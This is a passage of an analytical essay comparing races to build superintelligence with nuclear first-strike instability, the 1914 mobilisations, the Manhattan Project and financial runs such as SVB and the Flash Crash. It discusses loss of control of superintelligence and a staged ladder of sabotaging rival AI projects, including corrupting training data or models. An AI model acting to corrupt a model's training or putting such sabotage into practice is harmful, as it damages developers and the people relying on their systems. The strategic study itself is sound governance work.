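Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what an American system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Critch admits that the process would require people to solve very hard coordination problems and doesn't predict that they will. If every major country had to take part, the veto problem would return.

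The two men agree about much of the danger and disagree mainly about whether other people can be persuaded to act in time. A example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose cooperation has a 40 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe if nobody plans a pivotal act. If one developer plans one, its rivals find out and the chance falls to 20 percent. If cooperation then fails, the pivotal act has a 15 percent chance of working. With the plan, the overall chance of success is 20 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 80, or 32 percent, which is lower than the 40 percent without it.

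If cooperation has only a 10 percent chance without the plan and a 5 percent chance with it, the plan raises the overall chance from 10 to about 19 percent. If planning always halves the chance of cooperation, it does more good than harm whenever that chance without the plan is below about 26 percent.

The unilateralist's curse makes this choice more dangerous. Suppose that cooperation has a 40 percent chance of success, but one developer wrongly believes that its pivotal act has a 30 percent chance of working. The developer would estimate that its plan raises the overall chance of success from 40 to 44 percent, when the plan actually lowers that chance to 32 percent. Several well-meaning developers could make this calculation, and only one has to be overconfident for planning to start. The developers most likely to start planning are those that trust their own AI most and other people's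 judgment least.

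## Arms races and the fear of being struck first

Critch expects developers who fear an attack on their hardware to become more desperate and less careful. Governments have had a similar fear since long before AI. Strategists speak of first-strike instability when each side has reason to attack because it fears being attacked first. War can then break out even if both sides would prefer peace.

### How two sides that want peace can end up fighting

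The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar believes this.

Schelling turns this into a game between two countries. One country's payoffs are:

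| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **This country attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Schelling then adds a probability, *P*, that the other country will attack even though it shouldn't, perhaps because of an accident or because its leaders secretly want war. Holding back is now worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* on average, and attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *P*), so attacking is better if *P* is above 50 percent.

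If a successful surprise attack gains the attacker *h* and the victim loses the same amount, holding back is better as long as *P*, the chance that the other side attacks, is below 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.9, a chance of attack above 10 percent is enough to make a peaceful country strike first. The threshold also falls if the victim loses much more than the attacker gains. When *h* is 0.5, raising the victim's loss from 0.5 to 5 lowers the threshold from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

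Schelling found that each country's fear doesn't increase the other's if both know the two probabilities and calculate correctly. If *P* is 20 percent for each and *h* is 0.5, neither has reason to attack deliberately, both know this, and each one's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If *P* is 60 percent for just one of them, the other will strike first, and the country with the higher *P* will foresee this and attack too, so war goes from fairly unlikely to certain with no level of risk in between.

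Fear can grow step by step if people react nervously instead of calculating, or if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A country that thinks an attack has become more likely will demand less evidence before treating a radar blip as a missile. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its own by mistake, which gives the other country reason to demand less evidence too.

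Suppose that whenever one country's chance of a mistaken attack rises, the other's rises by half as much. If a political crisis raises one country's chance by 4 percentage points, the other's rises by 2, then the first's by another 1, and so on. The two chances end up about 5.3 and 2.7 points higher. If each country's chance instead rose by as much as the other's, both would keep rising without settling.

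Schelling's main remedy is to make surprise less useful. If *h* is 0.9 but a surprise attack works only half the time, the threshold rises from 10 to 55 percent. A country can therefore gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

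For the same reason, stability between two countries that can destroy each other depends on whether each could still hit back after being attacked. Two gunfighters could also kill each other, but whoever shot first usually survived.

### Arming for defence and promising restraint

A country that arms only to defend itself can still frighten others. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when other countries can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

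| | Others can tell the difference | Others cannot tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking is easier** | Aggression pays, but preparations for it give a warning | Even peaceful countries need weapons that threaten others |
| **Defending is easier** | Countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Countries alarm each other but can still make themselves fairly safe |

The top right corner is the most dangerous. AI may well belong there, since the same model can find software weaknesses for people who want to repair or exploit them.

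War is expensive, so two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational leaders might still go to war. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it. Or they may know of a settlement that both prefer but have no way to hold each other to a promise to keep it.

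Suppose countries A and B share a territory that produces 100 a year for ten years. If they fought over all of it today, each would have an even chance of winning, and the war would cost each country 100. Fighting is therefore worth 500 − 100 = 400 to each on average. If they instead agree that A gets 55 a year and B gets 45, they receive 550 and 450, so both do better than they would by fighting.

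But suppose A will become much stronger after the first year and would then have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. Over the remaining nine years, A could expect 710 if it fought and 495 if it kept its promise. B could expect to lose 10 by fighting, so it would have to accept almost any terms. Knowing this, B expects at most 100 if it waits, even if A gives it all of the first year's income. B therefore fights today for an expected 400, even though A may sincerely intend to share.

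A country starts a preventive war to avoid being weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it expects an attack very soon. Fearon treats these as two separate commitment problems, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory, as a third. Powell (2006) shows that all three share the same basic mechanism.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. A country about to build one can promise not to use it against its rivals, but the rivals will have no way to enforce the promise afterwards. Such a promise is less credible when people expect the technology to be more powerful.

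### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Nearly four weeks passed before Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a limit of 48 hours. After that, events moved much faster:

- **26 July:** Britain proposed a conference of four powers.
- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- **30 July:** Russia ordered general mobilization, a day after the tsar had ordered it and then changed his mind.
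- **31 July:** Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop.
- **1 August:** Germany declared war on Russia.
- **4 August:** German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

Mobilization meant calling up millions of reservists and moving them to the border by train on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization left it less time. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège almost immediately, so for Germany mobilizing practically meant invading, while other countries could mobilize and wait at the border.

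French generals felt the same pressure. Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean giving up at least 15 kilometres of territory. And when the Kaiser briefly hoped on 1 August to fight only Russia, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. (Hermann von Staab, a German railway officer, later wrote a book arguing that it could have been done.)

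Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that these leaders badly misjudged the technology of their time. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured the defender, but armies and politicians across Europe believed that attackers would win quickly. In Schelling's terms, they thought *h* was large when it was small. This made them more willing to mobilize early, keep their plans secret and present other governments with faits accomplis. They discovered their mistake only after they had gone to war and the fighting had settled into trenches.

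Other historians deny that timetables forced anyone into war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), points out that Russian leaders knew general mobilization would very probably mean war with Germany, and ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders were willing to start a major war to expand their power, and Keir Lieber (2007) argued that they did not expect a short war or enter the war by accident.

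German leaders also feared Russia's growing strength. Moltke told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. This is Fearon's commitment problem, since Russia couldn't have credibly promised not to use its new strength against Germany.

If Trachtenberg is right, the timetables had a smaller effect than the popular story suggests, giving leaders who already expected war a reason to begin it that week instead of the next. But even a short delay might have mattered. On the night of 29 July, the German chancellor was urging Austria-Hungary to limit its campaign and negotiate, and Russia's general mobilization the next day left very little time for this to work. It is impossible to know whether Austria-Hungary would have listened.

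### The race to build an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a rival that had effectively dropped out. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Their fear was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany's bomb programme remained small.

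In November 1944, an American intelligence team called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the United States wouldn't have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

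Work on the bomb continued because the United States was still fighting Japan, it had spent enormous sums, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later said he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year, once he was convinced that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. According to him, some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some stayed because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

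A race can outlast the rival that prompted it. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had its own staff, budget and uses, and none of these depended on Germany. Those who objected had little time. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The next day, 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had been given detailed terms and had still refused to surrender. Truman doesn't seem to have seen the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

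The Manhattan Project is also a rare case of people setting a limit on the risk of destroying the world. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by causing nitrogen in the air to fuse. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million and that the calculations put the risk below that limit.

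Hendrycks and his co-authors present this story as a model for AI, where they think rivalry could lead officials to accept a risk above 10 percent. But the story is not very reliable. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, and Bethe later said that there had never been a meaningful probability to calculate. Their paper also places the conversation after Germany's defeat, when there was less reason to hurry, whereas Compton's memoir places it in the summer of 1942. If the memoir is right, the story is more encouraging, because the scientists took the danger seriously while they still feared a German bomb.

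Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The opposite reasoning usually drives a race. Even so, a few physicists decided in secret, for all of humanity, whether to accept that risk. Their written report came in 1946, after the United States had exploded five bombs. It concluded that burning air would always lose heat faster than it produced it, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable.

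AI developers cannot do an equivalent calculation. Physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to put a limit on them, but nobody has a theory for calculating the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

### Minutes to decide

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how little time nuclear weapons can leave to make a decision. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Missiles from American bases would take about half an hour to arrive. Within that time, officers had to evaluate the warning, inform their superiors and give the leadership enough time to respond.

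Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Nobody knows how close the world came to war, because Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, though they would have had less time to do so.

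A made-up example shows why the political situation matters in such cases. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1 percent of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm is real about half the time. The September 1983 alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

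### Whether arms races lead to war

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened or nearly did. To find out whether arms races usually lead to war, political scientists have counted disputes between major powers, including those that ended without war.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Paul Diehl (1983) repeated the analysis with different definitions and got a very different result.

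| | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Wallace and Diehl disagreed partly about how to count wars. Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so a single world war could supply many of his cases. Diehl combined cases that were hardly independent of each other, such as Germany's disputes with Russia, France and Britain in 1914.

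Wallace and Diehl also measured arms races differently. Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so a very rapid build-up by one country could look like a race between both. Diehl counted an arms race only if both countries had increased military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years.

Diehl's results don't prove that races are harmless, because he studied so few of them. If every dispute had a 14 percent chance of leading to war, with or without a race, 3 or more out of 12 disputes would lead to war about one time in five.

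Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by applying the rival measures to the same set of disputes. She found that disputes during arms races were more likely to lead to war, and that some of the apparent exceptions involved countries that went to war within the next five years. Many of the other exceptions occurred after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave the major powers a strong reason to stop short of war.

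On balance, the evidence suggests that arms races are a warning sign of war, at least between countries without nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence that they cause wars, since countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. The studies also measure military spending over several years. A race to superintelligence might involve one sudden change in power, and none of the disputes in the studies included anything like that.

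### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect fear of being overtaken to restrain AI development. They argue that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a country that anticipates this has little reason to try. They call this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a regime may be the default.

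The sabotage could become more severe in stages:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, for example by breaking into employees' phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
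5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want data centres to stay vulnerable, and suggest that countries agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also propose building data centres far from cities, making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

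Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until after an attack, if enough of its weapons survive. Schelling wanted those weapons to be invulnerable so that nobody would need to hurry. A saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be too powerful to attack. If nobody knows when that point will come, the safest time to attack is early. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage a race, but it could create first-strike instability.

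Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the threat. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think a country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

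The threat of sabotage is hard to make credible. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster for the government. Sabotage would stop the project half the time, reducing the danger to 10 percent, but it could also start an equally disastrous war. Sabotage therefore makes sense only if the chance of war is below about 11 percent. If it works only one time in ten, because the rival has backups and can start again, that limit falls to about 2.5 percent. If the government instead puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent and sabotage works half the time, it might accept a 40 percent chance of war.

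So the threat is weakest early on, when the danger still looks small, and becomes credible when leaders are most frightened. Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, that what leaders believe matters more here than what AI can really do. In the same collection, Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could test such a strike and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If he is right, attacking a data centre to prevent such a strike would be a terrible mistake, much like the faith in quick offensives before 1914, but it would still start a war.

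Hendrycks and his co-authors note that tampering with a training run is easy to hide because training runs are unpredictable. This helps a saboteur who wants to avoid a crisis, but an attack that nobody notices can't serve as a warning to stop. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation work poorly against attackers whom the victim can't identify. A government might also mistake an ordinary failed training run for sabotage and retaliate.

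Katzke and Futerman turn the argument for a race against itself. Suppose the United States races because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. China would then have every reason to attack the American project first. They see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is. But then the United States has no Chinese project to race against.
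- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely with such large data centres and so many employees.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

Chinese espionage doesn't help the leader either. If it works, China can steal the results and keep up, and if it fails, China has more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants to gain a decisive advantage without risking a war. It doesn't apply to a government that wants better AI for its economy and expects no decisive advantage. It also assumes that the countries involved are rational and well informed, which the leaders of 1914 showed we can't take for granted.

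Katzke and Futerman conclude that restraint should be possible even without perfect inspections. In their illustrative game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice in every case and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is low because they assume winning is worth very little, so the argument won't persuade a government that expects to control the AI it builds.

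Experts also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when countries are unsure what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps' proposal depends on openness, because a fast race in secret would leave countries unsure what their rivals have while also encouraging them to cut corners.

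### Where the comparison with arms races fails

Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so mixed that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They admit that this would change if developers could train such a system with much less computing power or spread the training across many sites.

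It is also less clear who is racing. Generals drew up the mobilisation timetables of 1914, and the American government ran the Manhattan Project. Private companies now build the most powerful AI systems and sell them to the public while developing the next ones. A government may not know how far its own companies have got, so it can't reliably reassure a foreign one. An attack on a company's data centre might also cut off hospitals and businesses that use its services, perhaps including some in the attacker's own country. That makes a physical attack less attractive than one on a secret weapons laboratory, but it also means a government that wants superintelligence could hide the work in a commercial data centre.

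The third difference is that the winner of an AI race may lose control of what it has built, whereas a country that strikes first in Schelling's game gains something. When *h* is 0.9 in that game, a 10 percent chance of attack is enough to make a country strike. Now suppose that the choice is whether to race, and that any race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that leaves both countries with −1. Racing alone is then worth 0.33 instead of 0.9, and a country should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 52 percent likely to race.

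As in Conitzer's coordination game, a shared danger reduces the trust that the two countries need, but only if both recognise it. The physicists of 1942 could agree on whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they could all check the same equations. If one government puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and the other puts it at zero, the second will still race at the slightest suspicion, and the first has to take that into account.

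## Races in financial markets

Bank customers can be caught in the same trap as Schelling's two countries, where each side acts first only because it fears the other will. There are far more such cases in finance than in the history of war, and regulators have tried several ways to give people more time.

### Why people run on a bank

A bank lets customers withdraw their money at any time, but it lends most of that money out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement can work well or collapse, depending only on what customers expect each other to do.

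*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes a bank in which 100 people each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in projects that double the money after two years but return only the original sum if ended after one. After a year, 25 of the depositors will need their money, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two.

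If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank pays them $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which is enough to give the other 75 people $1.81 each. But the more people withdraw early, the less is left for those who wait:

| Customers who withdraw after one year | What each of the others gets after two years |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

Waiting is worth less than $1.28 once more than about 56 people withdraw. A customer who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, even if they don't need the money. If everyone does this, the first 78 people in the queue get $1.28 each and the bank has almost nothing left for the other 22. The average across all 100 people is $1. Without a bank, each person could have invested alone and been certain of getting $1 after one year or $2 after two.

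Diamond's bank run example is a coordination game like Conitzer's game with the flammable house, but with 100 players. He points out that a false newspaper story could start a run even if many customers knew it was false, because they might expect others to believe it.

The Cato Institute objects that runs have rarely destroyed otherwise sound banks, and people usually run because a bank is already in trouble. If so, a run is mostly a response to bad news rather than a self-fulfilling fear. The largest one-day run in American history had elements of both.

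### Thirty-six hours at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Government insurance covers only $250,000 per customer for each type of account, so about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. SVB had also bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, it had $15.1 billion of losses that it hadn't yet had to record, against only about $16 billion of shareholders' equity.

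On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise new capital. On Thursday, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, describe how SVB tried to borrow enough to pay them:

- It asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which lends to other banks, for $20 billion. That bank raises money by selling bonds, and there wasn't enough of the working day left to sell so many.
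- It then asked the same bank to transfer $20 billion of SVB's collateral to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, which can create the money it lends. The bank couldn't complete the necessary steps that day.
- Finally, it asked BNY Mellon, which held some of its government bonds, to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon extended its own deadline, but the Fed's transfer system closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time. The Fed wanted a test transfer first, there was no time for one, and the Fed declined to stay open.

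The bonds reached the Fed on Friday morning. By then, SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion that day, and California's regulator closed the bank before it could open.

Even if the transfer had gone through on Thursday, $20 billion would have covered only a fifth of what customers wanted to withdraw on Friday. It could have saved SVB only if the news had persuaded most of them to stay, or if the Fed had lent much more. Scott and Kortje think SVB was solvent and that better emergency lending might have prevented the crisis, but the California regulator cited insolvency as well as a shortage of cash.

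The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was much faster than the 1984 run on Continental Illinois. SVB lost 25 percent of its funding in one day, while Continental Illinois lost 30 percent over seven business days, or about 4 percent a day. The economist Darrell Duffie notes that more money left SVB in a day than the Fed had assumed in its liquidity rule would leave in a month.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) gives smartphones a smaller role in the speed of the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) than many people did. Large companies could already move money electronically in 1984. SVB's customers were unusual because many of them talked to each other in group chats and had the same investors, who told them to leave, so they decided to withdraw their money sooner.

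Regulators could have acted in the years before they ran short of time on Thursday. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of SVB's failure, Fed supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They issued a formal finding only in November 2022 and were still planning to lower the bank's rating when it collapsed.

The run spread to 21 other banks. When Signature Bank ran short of cash on Friday, the Fed did keep its transfer system open late and lend the bank money, but Signature still failed on Sunday. More time helps a bank only if the bank can use it to convince customers that their money is safe.

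### The race to trade first

In a bank run, the customers at the front of the queue get their money. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade in tiny fractions of a second, compete all day to be first in a queue.

Suppose a firm in New York offers shares at $100 each in a fund that tracks the American stock market. Prices then jump in Chicago, and each share is now worth $100.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. All ten see the news at the same time and are equally fast, but the exchange handles messages one at a time. The firm that made the offer therefore has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. To cover these losses, it has to charge ordinary investors a little more on every trade.

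Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the race among trading firms to be fastest. In a simple example, four equally fast firms compete for prizes worth $100 million a year, so each expects to win $25 million. A faster connection costs $10 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins everything and is left with $90 million. If all four buy it, each is left with $15 million, and a firm that refused would get nothing. Every firm therefore buys the connection, although the total prize is no larger and all four would be better off if none had bought it.

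Budish and his co-authors studied a common trade that exploits price gaps between stock-index futures in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, because firms had become much faster. The typical profit per contract hardly changed. In AI development, by contrast, faster research could produce a better product as well as improve a developer's position in the race.

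It was hard to measure the whole problem because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts, so they show who won a race but not that anyone else took part. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, got round this by obtaining every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies during nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

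- **How often firms race.** There were 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute.
- **How close the races are.** The winner most commonly beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message had actually arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange put it first.
- **How much trading they involve.** Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume.
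- **Who wins.** Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2. The cost of races, spread over all the trading outside them, was about 0.005%, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that races cost around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though that figure depends on how well nine weeks of trading in London represent other markets. They also acknowledge that computerised trading as a whole has made investing cheaper.

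Budish and his co-authors propose ending the race with frequent batch auctions. Instead of handling orders one at a time, an exchange would collect them for, say, a tenth of a second and fill them all at a single price. A firm that was 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is one-thousandth of each interval. Even then, several fast firms wanting the same shares would have to outbid each other, so most of the profit would go to the seller. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that removing these races would cut one standard measure of trading costs by 17 percent.

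This remedy removes most of the reward for being slightly faster, so it doesn't depend on firms slowing down out of goodwill. The delay is too short for an ordinary investor to notice.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down that day because of worries about Greek debt, plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the plunge to one very large sale.

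At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders and others bought what the program sold. But high-frequency traders don't hold much for long, and from 2:41 they sold heavily for about three minutes. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even if nobody new wants to buy. By 2:45, high-frequency traders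 were mostly passing contracts to each other.

According to the official count quoted in Mother Jones (2010), investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000. The fund manager's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change and cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* supports its account. It reports that the large seller's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. After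 the pause, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold before. Buyers had come back, so the recovery didn't depend on the large seller stopping.

Nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, since falling prices might soon have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also didn't protect many individual stocks, which lost their buyers from 2:45, and some shares in large companies briefly traded for a penny.

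*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) compared high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash of 6 May 2010 with their behaviour on the three previous days. It found that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. These traders did not start the crash, but they also did not provide more liquidity when others most needed it. A crisis can therefore happen without any program malfunctioning, if each follows rules that its owner finds sensible on an ordinary day.

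### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure of Knight Capital, one of the largest firms trading American shares, on 1 August 2012 began with an ordinary mistake. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight trading servers and forgot the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new system's orders switched it on.

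The old function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares filled, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

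During the Flash Crash, the exchange could pause trading without knowing why prices were falling. Knight had no automatic limit to stop its trading when losses grew too large, so people had to find the cause before they could stop it, and their first guess made things worse. The fault was carelessness, which can cause this kind of failure even when a firm has no rival to beat. Competition may still have contributed, because Knight was preparing for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange that started that morning.

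### Ways to stop a run

Banks and exchanges can remove people's reasons to rush or stop them from acting for a while.

In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it would pay only the first 25 people who asked to withdraw early. The others would then know that they would each get $1.81 if they waited, so they would have no reason to withdraw early, and the bank might never need to turn anyone away. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people need their money early. If 40 people have medical bills, a limit of 25 leaves 15 of them without cash.

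Deposit insurance prevents bank runs by promising to pay everyone however many people withdraw. Diamond argues that governments can make this promise more credibly than private insurers because they can raise taxes. But customers who feel safe stop watching what their bank does. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business notes that an insured bank may take excessive risks because it knows they won't cause a run. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, American authorities also protected deposits above the insurance limit. That helped to calm the panic, but it may have made large depositors elsewhere less careful.

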